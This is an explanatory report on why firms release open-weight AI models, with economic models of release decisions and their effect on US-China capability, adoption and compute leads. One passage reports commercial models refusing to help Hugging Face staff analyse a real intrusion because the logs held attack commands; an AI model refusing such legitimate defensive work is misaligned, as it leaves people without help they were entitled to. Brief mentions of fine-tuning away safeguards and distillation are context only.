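# Open-weight AI models released for commercial advantage and their effect on national leads

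## Open weights, the firms that release them, and what a national lead is

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Meta made releasing weights popular with its Llama language models from 2023, and Chinese firms such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have since built much of their business around it. Firms do this partly out of a belief in open science, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also points to strategic motives, and these tend to matter more to a company with shareholders. Governments have a separate interest, because developers in rival countries can download the models too. Critics in Washington have complained that American firms were handing part of a national lead to China.

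The release of Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024 is a typical case. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a business reason for it, saying that Meta had spent years building its services on Apple's closed platform and did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system again (Shibu, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'*). The day after the release, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) posted *Llama3.1-8B-Chinese-Chat*, a version of the smallest new model. They had trained it further on more than 100,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse, to make it useful to Chinese speakers.

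Much the same had happened a year before, when Meta announced Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. The Chinese Llama Community, a group of developers who adapt Meta's models to Chinese, started on 19 July, had working download links on 20 July and published its own Chinese version of a mid-sized Llama 2 model on 23 July. The release brought Meta the wide use it wanted and gave developers in China a model they had not had to pay to train.

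### What a download contains

During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of numerical dials until the system can predict and then generate text, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The final settings are the weights, or parameters, and they hold most of what the model has learned. A model's size is usually measured by how many weights it has. The model that Wang and colleagues adapted has about 8 billion, while Kimi K3, which the Beijing firm Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. At two bytes per weight, the smaller model takes up about 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold, and the larger about 5.6 terabytes.

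A closed model is one whose developer keeps this file on private servers. Users reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that lets other software send requests and receive answers. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude work this way.

Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model privately, without sending data back to the developer, which matters to hospitals and banks. The hardware doesn't have to be specialized. Meta's Muse Spark, which has 816 billion parameters, runs on two top-end Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

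The holder can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data to adapt it to a task. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch, and the result is called a derivative model. Fine-tuning can add the ability to converse in Chinese, as in the two cases above, but it can also remove the developer's safeguards.

A less obvious benefit of open weights is that engineers can study a published model to learn about its architecture and something of how its makers trained it. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, reports that by mid-2024 leading laboratories had already built models on Llama 2's design that performed about as well as Llama 2. Those laboratories trained their own weights but followed Meta's recipe, as far as Meta had disclosed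 it.

Finally, a company with servers can host the model and sell access to it. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, it stopped taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other firms could serve the customers that Moonshot could not. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that this makes outside providers' hardware part of the model's distribution system.

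Firms that release a model's weights usually keep the training data private, and often the training code too. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, therefore distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which he says should come with enough information and code for outsiders to study and modify the whole system. Researchers still dispute how much disclosure that requires. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* treats openness as a matter of degree, with many levels between a fully closed model and full publication.

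The Chinese Llama Community's experience shows how developers are limited by what a release of weights leaves out. Chinese text made up only 0.13% of Llama 2's training data. Fine-tuning was quick and cheap, but it could only draw out the little Chinese the model already had, and the group itself described this as treating the symptoms. To go further, the developers had to resume the model's basic training on Chinese text, using their own data and computing power. By September 2023 they had trained it on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of Chinese. Downloading a model also gives no right to the next version. The firm can keep that version private, leaving anyone who built on the old weights with a model that becomes outdated.

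Keeping weights private does not stop all copying. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This requires only the outputs, so a developer can distill a closed model through the same interface that paying customers use.

### Why a developer cannot take a release back

OpenAI closed the accounts of groups with links to foreign states that were using ChatGPT in cyber operations. NTIA concludes from this that the developer of a closed model can cut off users, and that hostile users turn to closed models even when open ones are available.

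A developer cannot switch off an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. It can delete the file from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but anyone with a copy can keep using it and pass it on. The French firm Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. Developers also cannot see who is running their models or for what. Licences still restrain users who choose to respect them. Meta's terms for Llama ruled out military use, but in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) found researchers at institutions of the People's Liberation Army using it anyway. Meta called the use unauthorised but had few means of stopping it.

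This is somewhat less true of very large models, which mostly run in commercial data centres. NTIA notes that a legal demand to take a model down has more force there than against a copy on a laptop. The demand has little effect, however, if the data centre is in a country whose courts will not enforce it.

### Two races, one inside the other

AI developers compete with one another for customers, staff and investment. States compete in AI for military, economic and political advantage, and each relies mostly on its country's developers, taken together, to do so. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) distinguishes races between companies, races between companies with state backing, and races between states. *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026) describes the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an arguably bigger one between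 the United States and China.

A release that helps one firm can still hurt its country's lead. Suppose an American company that lives on advertising publishes a model slightly weaker than the best one on the market, which a second American company sells through a paid interface. The advertising company loses almost no revenue, since it never sold access, and it gains users, outside improvements and more bargaining power with suppliers. The second company has to cut its prices and has less money to train its next model, which might have been the country's best. Meanwhile, developers in the rival country get a good model for free. Neither of these harms to the national lead appears in the advertising company's accounts. Economists call such a cost an externality, and the case against commercially motivated releases rests on the claim that this externality is large.

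NTIA describes several ways in which open weights released by American firms could help a rival country. The rival's firms can spend money on products instead of training, and its government can move subsidies to education or other technologies. Its armed forces can experiment with a capable model where no American company can watch. If American export controls have cut the country off from advanced chips, it also gets a model that it might have struggled to train itself.

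The extent of this harm depends on whether the rival already had a substitute, meaning another model that would serve a given user about as well as the one withheld. If Chinese engineers have an equally good domestic model, or a free one from France, an American release gives them very little, and withholding the model would have hurt its maker for no national gain. In July 2024, NTIA wrote that the contribution of American open models to rival countries' military and civil AI was unknown. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

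The same conflict exists in Beijing. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes a July 2026 speech in which President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source and also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep a fast-moving technology secure. Now that Chinese firms publish the strongest open-weight models, Chinese officials have their own reasons to ask what a release gives away.

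### Three things that people call a lead

The word "lead" covers at least three different advantages, and a release affects each of them differently.

A capability lead is how far a country's best models are ahead of a rival's, which analysts usually measure in months. The frontier is the set of most capable publicly released models at a given date, and the lag is the time from a frontier model's release to the release of a rival model that performs as well. If an American frontier model comes out in January and the first Chinese model to match it comes out in August, the lag is seven months. Hedlin wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (September 2026) that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese and that open models generally trailed the best closed American ones. Estimates of the gap that autumn ranged from three to nine months, according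 to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Because the best open models are now Chinese, the lag between open and closed models is nearly the same as the lag between China and the United States. This was not the case in 2023, when the best-known open models were Meta's.

"A rival's best models" can also mean either the best models the rival can use or the best it can build. When Meta publishes a model, the best model a Chinese company can use may improve immediately, but the best it can build improves only later, and only as far as its engineers learn from what they downloaded. A government should watch the models in use if it is worried about what a foreign army can run next month, but it has more reason to watch what the rival can build if it is worried about who will lead in five years.

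An adoption lead is an advantage in how widely a country's models are used and built on. Chan describes the race as being also about who uses the models and how. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* argues that a cheap, adequate model can win most of the customers because most office work does not need the most capable one. Measures of an adoption lead include downloads, the number of derivative models and the share of paid traffic.

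A single release can shrink the capability lead and enlarge the adoption lead. Llama gave Chinese laboratories access to an American model and gave developers in dozens of other countries a reason to build on American technology. NTIA expected that if good American models were free, some states would not develop their own, and that wide use would help the United States set international norms for AI. People will adopt a model only if it is good enough, but a better model also helps rivals more.

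The third lead is in computing power, meaning advanced chips and the data centres that house them. The United States has restricted China's access to such chips since 2022. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, put China roughly two years behind, citing founders of leading Chinese AI companies. Publishing weights does not transfer chips, but it can ease the effects of a shortage because whoever downloads a finished model does not have to train it. Running the model for millions of users still takes a great deal of hardware.

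It is disputed whether one kind of lead turns into another. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, sees a loop in which wide adoption speeds up improvement, which brings more adoption. As evidence, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) cites more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. That count shows wide adoption, but it does not by itself show that the outside work contributed to Alibaba's next model, as the loop requires.

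Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American debate confuses frontier capability with the inputs to AI (talent, electricity, data) and with its spread through the economy, and that many of these have little bearing on who has the best models. The distinction matters because people want a lead for different purposes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, values a capability lead because democracies can slow down for safety only by as much as they are ahead. An adoption lead does not give them that time. But someone concerned with which country's products and standards the rest of the world depends on may care less about a few months' lead at the frontier than about how widely each country's AI is already used. Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

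### Dates, 2023 to 2026

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) described the first Llama as part of the company's commitment to open science. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable* covered the fourth generation. Meta then changed course twice within a year. It launched a closed model, which Kahn covered in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026), and returned to open weights four months later, which Ars Technica covered in *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Amazon is the most recent entrant, and UA.News's *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* relayed CNBC's report of its release.

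| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | Meta announces LLaMA, with weights for approved researchers | Meta |
| 18–19 July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2; Chinese developers organise around it the next day | Chinese Llama Community |
| 23 July 2024 | Meta releases Llama 3.1 | Shibu |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with open weights | Scientific American |
| April 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4 | PYMNTS |
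| 8 April 2026 | Meta unveils Muse Spark as a closed model | Kahn |
| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot AI announces Kimi K3 | The Wire China |
| 27 July 2026 | Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K3's weights | Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) |
| August 2026 | Meta releases the small open-weight model Muse Glimmer | Ars Technica |
| 15 October 2026 | Meta publishes weights for a version of Muse Spark | CNA |
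| Early December 2026 | Amazon unveils its first open-weight model | UA.News |

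## Economic models of why a firm gives its weights away

A company that publishes its weights gives up most of what it could have charged for access, because other hosts can offer the same model. It has to recover the cost of training some other way, and for a leading model that cost was already tens of millions of dollars in 2023 (Habibi 2025, *Open Sourcing GPTs*). Economists and programmers have worked out several ways to do this, most of them before language models existed.

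### How a free model can pay

The oldest explanation concerns complements, which are products that people buy together, such as cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), by the programmer Joel Spolsky, argues that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." Commoditizing a product means getting many sellers to offer the same thing, so that its price falls towards cost. Microsoft, for example, kept the right to license its operating system to every maker of personal computers. Competition among the makers made computers cheap, and each computer sold needed a copy of Microsoft's system. IBM paid programmers to write free software because it was turning into a consulting company, and clients who saved on software could spend more on consultants.

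An AI model is a complement to chips, cloud computing and advertising. Suppose a business budgets $100 a month for an AI assistant, with $60 going to the model's developer and $40 to computing. If an equally good model becomes free, the business can spend some of the $60 on more computing, which helps companies that sell chips or rent out servers. A company that earns its money from advertising benefits more indirectly, because cheap models let it add features to its own products that keep people looking at its pages.

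Free models still take resources to use. Spolsky pointed out that free software requires time and retraining. Users of open weights need chips, specialist staff and ways to test and monitor the model, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes those who can manage all this as a small part of the market for AI services. These requirements limit how many customers a free model can take from a paid one, but cloud companies can sell services that meet them. A firm can also misjudge the strategy. Sun Microsystems sold computers, so it made sense to support free software that ran on them. But Sun also developed Java, which lets a program run on any maker's machine and so made its computers easier to replace.

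A firm can also profit from releasing its weights if the release forces a competitor that sells access to cut its prices. The motive may be defensive. Microsoft's browser was already free when Netscape decided to publish the code of its own, and Spolsky explained the decision as a way to stop Microsoft from becoming the only supplier and then charging for browsing through the price of Windows.

According to the standard-setting argument, a company benefits when many developers use its model, because they write software for its format and engineers learn its quirks. The company's next model fits those tools and skills as soon as it is released, and the company doesn't have to adapt its products to another firm's design. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) compares this to outsourcing, in which a lead firm hands work to outsiders but keeps some control over them. The control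 is weaker than in ordinary outsourcing, because competitors can adopt a published design and train their own weights, as laboratories did with Llama 2.

Finally, outsiders may improve the model. Habibi looked for evidence of this in activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, around the release of the first Llama on 24 February 2023. The study compared about 6,400 people who had worked on the code of language-model papers with about 4,800 contributors to unrelated software, excluding Meta's staff. The language-model researchers' activity dipped in the week of the release and then rose by 40 to 140%, depending on the method and the period. The rise was smaller but still clear in the days before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, so GPT-4 probably doesn't explain it. But Habibi had no record of who used Llama, and the researchers' activity had begun to grow slightly before the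 release. More activity in the field also doesn't necessarily lead to a better next model for Meta.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to estimate from firms' choices that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that firms must expect to learn enough from outside developers to improve later models. They inferred this future benefit by setting the costs at a level that fits what firms did, then assuming that expected learning makes up the difference between those costs and the immediate benefits. The same gap might appear if a firm opened its model mainly to hurt a competitor.

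### A firm that owns some of the applications

Habibi treats the choice as a trade-off between faster improvement and immediate income. The theory assumes one technology firm with its own AI model, many software producers, and a weaker model that is already free. The firm owns a share *m* of all the applications that could use a language model. In each period, it either publishes its model permanently or keeps it closed for one more period and sells access to the other producers.

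A producer who uses a model of quality *q* earns

profit = e^(−γx) (qk)^α − k − P

where *k* is the computing power the producer spends, *P* is the licence fee (zero for a free model), and *x* is how badly the application suits language models. The constant γ sets how fast profits fall as the fit gets worse, and α, which is below 1, means that extra computing brings less and less.

The most a producer will pay for the closed model is the difference between what it could earn with that model and with the free one. With Habibi's baseline α of 0.45 and a closed model of quality 110, the highest fee that any given producer would accept falls by half if the free model improves from 100 to 105. A free model can therefore substantially reduce a better closed model's revenue without matching its quality.

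While the firm keeps its model closed, only its own computing improves the model, and producers who refuse to pay for access improve the free rival instead. The firm therefore charges less than the price that would earn it the most today, so that fewer producers help the rival. Once the firm publishes the weights, outside producers' computing also adds to the model's quality, because they improve what they use.

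One prediction is that a firm will open a model that is only a little better than the best free one but keep a much better one closed, because the income from selling access grows with the lead. Another is that firms with neither few nor nearly all of the applications are the most likely to open their models. A firm with few applications stays closed because it gains little from a better model and needs the licence fees. A firm with nearly all of them stays closed because outsiders have little to add to its own efforts.

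The theory doesn't determine where "in between" lies, and Habibi warns against taking the parameter values literally, but patent data give a rough idea. Microsoft's applications covered 12% of the technical categories that appear in patent applications on text generation, and IBM's covered 25%. Even very large companies seem to own a modest share of the possible uses of language models, so they would have plenty to gain from outsiders.

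Habibi also tested the predictions on 86 AI models. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a model openly for every 10 points by which it beat the best open model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge scored out of 100. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to release a model openly than other commercial developers. The sample is small, and the large-firm group has only three companies, so Meta's release practices could account for much of the 21-point difference.

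In the theory, a firm benefits from a productive open-source community when its lead is small, but earns more if that community is weak when its lead is large. A firm with a large lead would therefore have a commercial reason to lobby for limits on open releases, even if it were sincerely worried about safety.

### An incumbent that expects a competitor

Habibi's firm faces a free rival but no new commercial one. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) adds a commercial entrant. In the first period, an incumbent developer sets a high or low fee for running its model and decides how open to make its documentation, tools, legal rights and weights. A deployer, a company that builds an application on somebody else's model, then decides how much to invest in adapting it. In the second period, the entrant offers a competing model at the low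 fee, and the deployer stays or switches.

Openness works in both directions. It makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more and gains experience that makes staying attractive. But the deployer can reuse some of the published material when it adapts the entrant's model, which makes leaving cheaper. When the two developers offer the same terms in the second period, the deployer stays if

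k × Q ≥ η

where *Q* is how much it adapted the model in the first period, η is how open the incumbent was, and *k* is how much that experience lowers the cost of continuing.

The incumbent has three strategies worth considering, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The table shows what their formulas give for one of their illustrations, in which openness runs from 0 to 1.5 and the fee is either 0.5 or 2.5.

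| Strength of learning (k) | Best strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Deployer's later choice | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | Entrant | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Incumbent | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Incumbent | 9.0 |

When experience matters little, the incumbent will lose the customer anyway, so it opens fully to encourage use and charges as much as it can in the meantime. When experience matters more, the customer is worth keeping, so the incumbent holds material back to avoid helping the entrant. When experience matters a great deal, charging a low fee builds so much of it that the incumbent can be more open again and still keep the customer. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a very open release whether the firm is confident of keeping its customers or has given up on keeping them.

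A law requiring full openness could backfire in this setting. In the last row of the table, the incumbent would respond by raising its fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and the deployer's first-period adaptation would fall by about two fifths. With these numbers, the second-period gain from easier switching still outweighs the loss, but if learning were slightly stronger, it would not, and total welfare would fall. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. The trap can disappear if deployers can carry their experience over to another model.

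### Openness by degrees

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the bargain between the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist company that improves the model for one field, leaving out competitors. A regulator first announces how open a model must be to count as open source and what the penalty is for developers who fall short. The two companies agree how to divide revenue. The developer then picks a level of openness between 0 and 1, and the specialist decides how much to improve the model.

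More openness makes the specialist's work cheaper, so the finished product improves, but the developer gives up its share of the revenue and gains only reputation. Suppose a model has a starting performance of 1, very low running costs, and a reputational benefit worth a tenth of final performance. Opening it fully would raise final performance to about 1.5 but leave the developer with a loss of 0.85, whereas keeping it almost closed would earn the developer about 0.49. Developers of strong models therefore stay closed, while those with weak models may open them partially because they need the specialist's help to make a product worth selling.

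Habibi reaches a similar result in a different way, which makes the result more credible, but some of what Qiu and colleagues find follows from their assumptions. They assume that a better model is more expensive to open, on the grounds that documentation and safety work grow with performance. They also assume that the developer has no advertising, chips or cloud services to sell.

Regulation has three possible effects in their analysis. For weak models, a suitable penalty can push the developer to a level of openness that leaves both companies better off. For stronger models, it can shift income from the developer to the specialist. If the penalty is too small for the level of openness required, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed, which benefits no one.

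### How well the predictions fit

Meta in 2023 was close to the firm Habibi describes. It had many products that could use a language model, no business selling access to one, and a model weaker than OpenAI's best. Google is harder to explain because it also has many products but keeps its largest models closed and releases smaller ones. The quality threshold can explain which models Google opens, but company size alone cannot explain why it behaved so differently from Meta.

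The theories disagree about chip makers. Habibi's reasoning implies that a chip maker should keep any good model closed and sell access, because it owns few applications, while the complement argument implies that it should give the model away, because every user needs chips. Nvidia is among the ten companies with the most public code for language-model papers in Habibi's data. This favours the complement argument, although a company gives up less by sharing code than by sharing weights.

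Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that cloud companies can do well whether models are open or closed. Alibaba, for example, publishes its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its servers. More generally, Jamison and Yu cite 2025 work by Leisten in which releasing a model's weights pays when the services sold alongside it are profitable enough.

Companies that earn their revenue by selling access to their models can be expected to keep the weights closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic mostly have. In *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026), an interview study, one participant said that start-ups rarely open their models because "the model itself is all they have". OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 is an exception that fits the quality threshold, since the company kept its flagship models closed.

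Habibi's theory fits late entrants worst. Moonshot AI is a young company that sells access, and Kimi K3 was one of the strongest open models when it came out, so the company's size and the model's quality both favor a closed release under the theory. The theory probably fails here because the only rival it includes is a free model. Moonshot also competed with better-known closed models from American firms, which limited what it could have earned by keeping its weights private. Weakening those competitors and winning developers' attention may have been worth more to Moonshot than the lost fees.

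### Whose gains the theories count

None of these three theories counts a foreign state's gain as a loss. Habibi's theory includes outside users only as customers and as a source of improvements, regardless of where they are. It also assumes that everyone uses the firm's model once it is published, and that nobody uses the weights to build a better one. Xu and colleagues add the entrant's profit to total welfare, so a Chinese entrant's profit would raise the total even if the incumbent were American. They also hold the basic quality of both models fixed, so a capability lead cannot change. Qiu and colleagues count the specialist's improvements as a benefit wherever the specialist is, and acknowledge that they leave out safety risks.

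Foster suggests that openness may let firms outside the leading group learn quickly enough to compete. Foster regards this as a possible benefit, and it is one for the firms that catch up.

Commey provides a simple way to put the missing cost back. A private laboratory chooses the release policy with the highest value of

profit − χ × harm

where χ is the share of the harm that falls on the laboratory itself. If a release would earn $100 million and do $1 billion of harm to others, the firm goes ahead whenever it expects to bear less than a tenth of that harm. Commey has attacks by people misusing the model in mind, but the externality of a lost national lead would enter in the same way.

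The same reasoning applies to firms that keep their weights private. Commey notes that a closed developer keeps its subscription income, its users' data and its hold over customers whether or not secrecy delays any adversary. Such a firm may withhold more than the public interest requires, so its warnings about what a release would give China also come from an interested party.

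## A model of how much lead a release gives up

Estimating what a rival country gains from a release requires knowing how long it would have gone without a comparable model if the firm had kept its weights private. Commey builds a theory around this delay. The theory's adversaries include state agencies and well-funded competitors, so it also applies to a rival state.

### How long withholding delays a rival

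Withholding a model delays a rival only until the rival gets a substitute. Commey treats the wait as random, with the same chance of success in every month. If substitutes arrive at a rate of λ a year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability that the rival still has no substitute after *t* years is exp(−λt). A release ends the wait at once. If having the model is worth *q* to the rival, the release adds

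q × exp(−λt)

to the rival's expected capability at time *t*. This gain equals *q* on the day of the release and then shrinks towards zero, because the rival becomes more and more likely to have found a substitute anyway. Added up over time, it comes to q/λ, the value of the model multiplied by the average wait.

A rival usually has several channels. Its engineers can train a comparable model themselves, distill one from a closed model's outputs, steal the weights or download another firm's release. The rival needs only the fastest of these, so if the channels are independent, their rates add up:

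λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

Suppose a rival has three channels, each with a rate of 1 a year. Any one of them alone would take 12 months on average, but together they have a rate of 3 a year and an average wait of 4 months. Closing one channel lowers the rate to 2 and raises the average wait to 6 months, a gain of only 2 months. Closing a second raises the average wait to 12 months, a gain of 6 more.

This matters when firms defend a release by pointing to substitutes. Suppose two of the three channels are releases by other firms. If only one firm holds back, the rival waits 2 months longer, but if both do, it waits 8 months longer. Each firm can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference. The International AI Safety Report (2025) warns that risks that look small when each release is judged separately can add up to a large one. The 8-month delay requires both firms to cooperate,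 however, and one of them may be in a country with no interest in cooperating.

The table compares a rival that would wait 14 months on average with one that would wait 4.

| Months after the decision | Chance of still having no substitute (average wait 14 months) | Chance of still having no substitute (average wait 4 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
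| 24 | 0.18 | 0.002 |

At six months, a release gives the slower rival about three times as much expected capability as it gives the faster one, and by two years the faster rival gains almost nothing from it.

These rates are illustrative. According to Commey, nobody has measured how long sophisticated actors need to get a substitute. Evaluators do measure the lag between models on benchmarks, but that lag can differ from the time a rival needs. A rival may steal or distill a model before any public release matches it, or may lack the hardware to run the public one when it comes. A model that matches another at coding may also be worse at the task the rival cares about. The measured lag also already reflects any help Chinese developers got from weights that American firms published, so the wait without those releases could have been longer.

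### Testing the assumptions

A constant rate implies that a rival that has worked on a substitute for a year is no closer to having one than on the day it started. This may be reasonable for theft, but research progress accumulates. Suppose a rival's own program is certain to deliver a substitute after exactly ten months. If the firm withholds its model, the rival will still lack one at month six, but a constant rate with the same average wait gives only a 0.55 probability of this. By month eleven, the rival has its own model and withholding no longer achieves anything, but the constant rate still gives a 0.33 probability that the rival lacks one. Against a rival with a steady research program, the formula therefore undervalues withholding early on and overvalues it later.

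The channels may not be independent either. A chip shortage slows both a rival's own research and its distillation, so having both channels helps less than the sum of their rates implies. But a rival that loses one channel may put more effort into the others. In Commey's model, each actor chooses how much effort to spend on getting a substitute, and the resulting equation implies that effort rises when an easy channel disappears, though not enough to make up for the loss. In the three-channel example, if the rival responded to losing one channel by speeding up the other two by a quarter, the average wait would rise from 4 months to 4.8 instead of 6.

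The basic formula also gives the rival a usable copy on the day of the release. That is unrealistic for the largest models. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3. In an extension, Commey adds a fixed setup time ℓ. The release then shortens the average wait by

exp(−λℓ) / λ

instead of 1/λ. With a setup time of three months, a release costs 1.9 months of delay instead of 4 against the faster rival, and 11.3 instead of 14 against the slower one. A state with large data centers would probably need less time than that, while a small company might never manage it.

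For a national lead, the most serious omission in Commey's theory is that rivals can learn from a release, as laboratories did from Llama 2. In the theory, a rival either has an adequate model or doesn't, and getting today's model has no effect on how quickly it can build the next one. If studying a release raised the rate of a rival's own research from 1 to 1.5 a year, the average wait for a substitute for the next withheld model would fall from 4 months to 3.4, and the rival would keep that advantage for later models. The formula therefore measures how a release changes the best model a rival can use, but may miss much of the change in the best model it can build. A release could also slow a rival's development, because a government with a good free model has less reason to pay for training its own.

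### What a release adds at home

Domestic users also get the released model, and Commey applies the same formula to them. In Commey's illustrative starting values, ordinary defenders, such as people who maintain software, find substitutes at a rate of 0.7 a year, an average wait of 17 months. Six months after a release, the model has added 0.70*q* to their expected capability, compared with 0.22*q* for a rival whose average wait would have been 4 months. The rival gains more only if the model is at least 3.2 times as useful to it. The comparison reverses if the rival is slower than the defenders to find substitutes. With rates of 0.2 a year for the rival and 1.5 for the defenders, a release adds 0.82*q* to the rival's expected capability after a year and only 0.22*q* to the defenders'.

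Many domestic users can pay for the closed model, so they lose less from withholding than these figures suggest. But paid access sometimes fails. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial models. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work on their own servers with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. In this case, too, a Chinese release had already supplied what an American one might have. Commey notes that nobody has run a matched comparison, so it is unclear how much time using GLM 5.2 saved.

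When the rival already has an adequate substitute, Commey finds that releasing the model with safeguards is better than withholding it if

b + d − m > ρ × I

where *b* is the yearly benefit to ordinary users, *d* is the yearly harm that defenders prevent with the model, *m* is the yearly cost of extra misuse by others, *I* is the one-time cost of being unable to recall the weights, and ρ is the discount rate. At Commey's illustrative discount rate of 35%, a one-time cost of $1 billion would require net benefits of more than $350 million a year.

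A government might also want selected domestic users to have the model before everyone else. This head start is useful only if they put it to work before the rival finds a substitute and before the public release. If they deploy it at a rate of μ a year and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × [1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)]

With a one-year head start and Commey's starting value of 2.5 for μ, the probability is 72% if the rival's average wait is 14 months and 45% if it is 4 months.

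Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and keeping the weights private was best in 18% of them. That share was 25% in the quarter of the range where adversaries were slowest to find substitutes, and 13% in the quarter where they were fastest. The assumed benefits of openness made a bigger difference, with the share falling from 31.5% in the lowest quarter of their range to 6.5% in the highest. Allowing more extreme assumptions raised the overall share from 18% to 32%, so these shares are not probabilities that secrecy is the right policy.

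### When the firm and the country disagree

A firm that counts only its share χ of the harm can make a different decision than its country would. The country bears all of the harm to its lead, but it also gets benefits that the firm can't charge for.

The figures in this example are invented. Each month of delay that a release gives up costs the country $50 million. Other domestic firms and users gain $400 million from a release, and χ is 5%. An advertising company would earn an extra $100 million by releasing its model, while a company that sells access to its model would lose $100 million.

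| Firm | Rival's average wait without the release | Firm's net gain from releasing | Country's net gain from releasing | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising company | 14 months | $65 million | −$200 million | Releases against the national interest |
| Advertising company | 4 months | $90 million | $300 million | Releases in the national interest |
| Company selling access | 14 months | −$135 million | −$400 million | Withholds in the national interest |
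| Company selling access | 4 months | −$110 million | $100 million | Withholds against the national interest |

In the top row, the harm is 14 × $50 million, or $700 million. The advertising company bears $35 million of this, which leaves it $65 million ahead. The country gains the company's $100 million and the other users' $400 million but loses $700 million.

The country's interest depends on how soon the rival would find a substitute, but neither company's choice does. If the advertising company had to bear 20% of the harm, it would withhold the model when the rival would otherwise wait 14 months for a substitute and still release it when the wait would be 4 months, as the country would prefer. Making the other company bear more of the harm would make it less willing to release. It would need a subsidy or other reward worth more than $110 million to release the model.

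A firm can also damage the national lead while improving its own position in the race. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) assumes that each developer cares about its position relative to its best competitor. A release moves the developer forward by δ, because outsiders improve the model and good researchers become easier to recruit. It also moves each competitor forward by some Δ, because competitors can build on the model and learn from it. The developer benefits if δ is larger than the improvement in the best competitor's position. Developers that are far behind have more reason to open their models, since the leaders have little to learn from them.

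In this theory, a developer's choice depends only on its best competitor, which may be a firm from its own country. Suppose the leading American firm is at position 10, a second American firm is at 8 and the leading Chinese firm is at 5. The second American firm releases a model, which moves it forward by 1, the American leader by 0.5 and the Chinese firm by 3. The second firm benefits from the release because it is now 1.5 behind the leader instead of 2, but the American lead over China has fallen from 5 to 2.5. Meta was in roughly the second firm's position in 2023, although nobody knows the real values of δ and Δ.

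### What a smaller lead does to the race

How much a month of lead is worth depends partly on what the leader would do with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives a fuller version of Amodei's point that a lead gives time for safety. Bostrom mainly discusses publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, but the argument also applies to weights to the extent that they help others reach the frontier.

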